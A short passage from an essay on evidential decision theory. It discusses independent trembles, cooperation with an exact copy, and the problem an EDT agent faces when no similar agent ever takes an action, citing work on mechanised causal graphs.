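A defender of EDT can accept the theorem too, and can use independent trembles whenever she believes that the state is unrelated to her action. But if she always uses them, she has to give up cooperating with an exact copy of herself. She also loses one of EDT's advantages when she relies on the limit. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that an EDT agent needs no causal model, because it can observe what similar agents do in the same decision and what they get. If no similar agent ever takes the action, there is nothing to observe. She then has to say what would have led her to take it and what else would have been true, which is close to the causal information she had hoped to do without.
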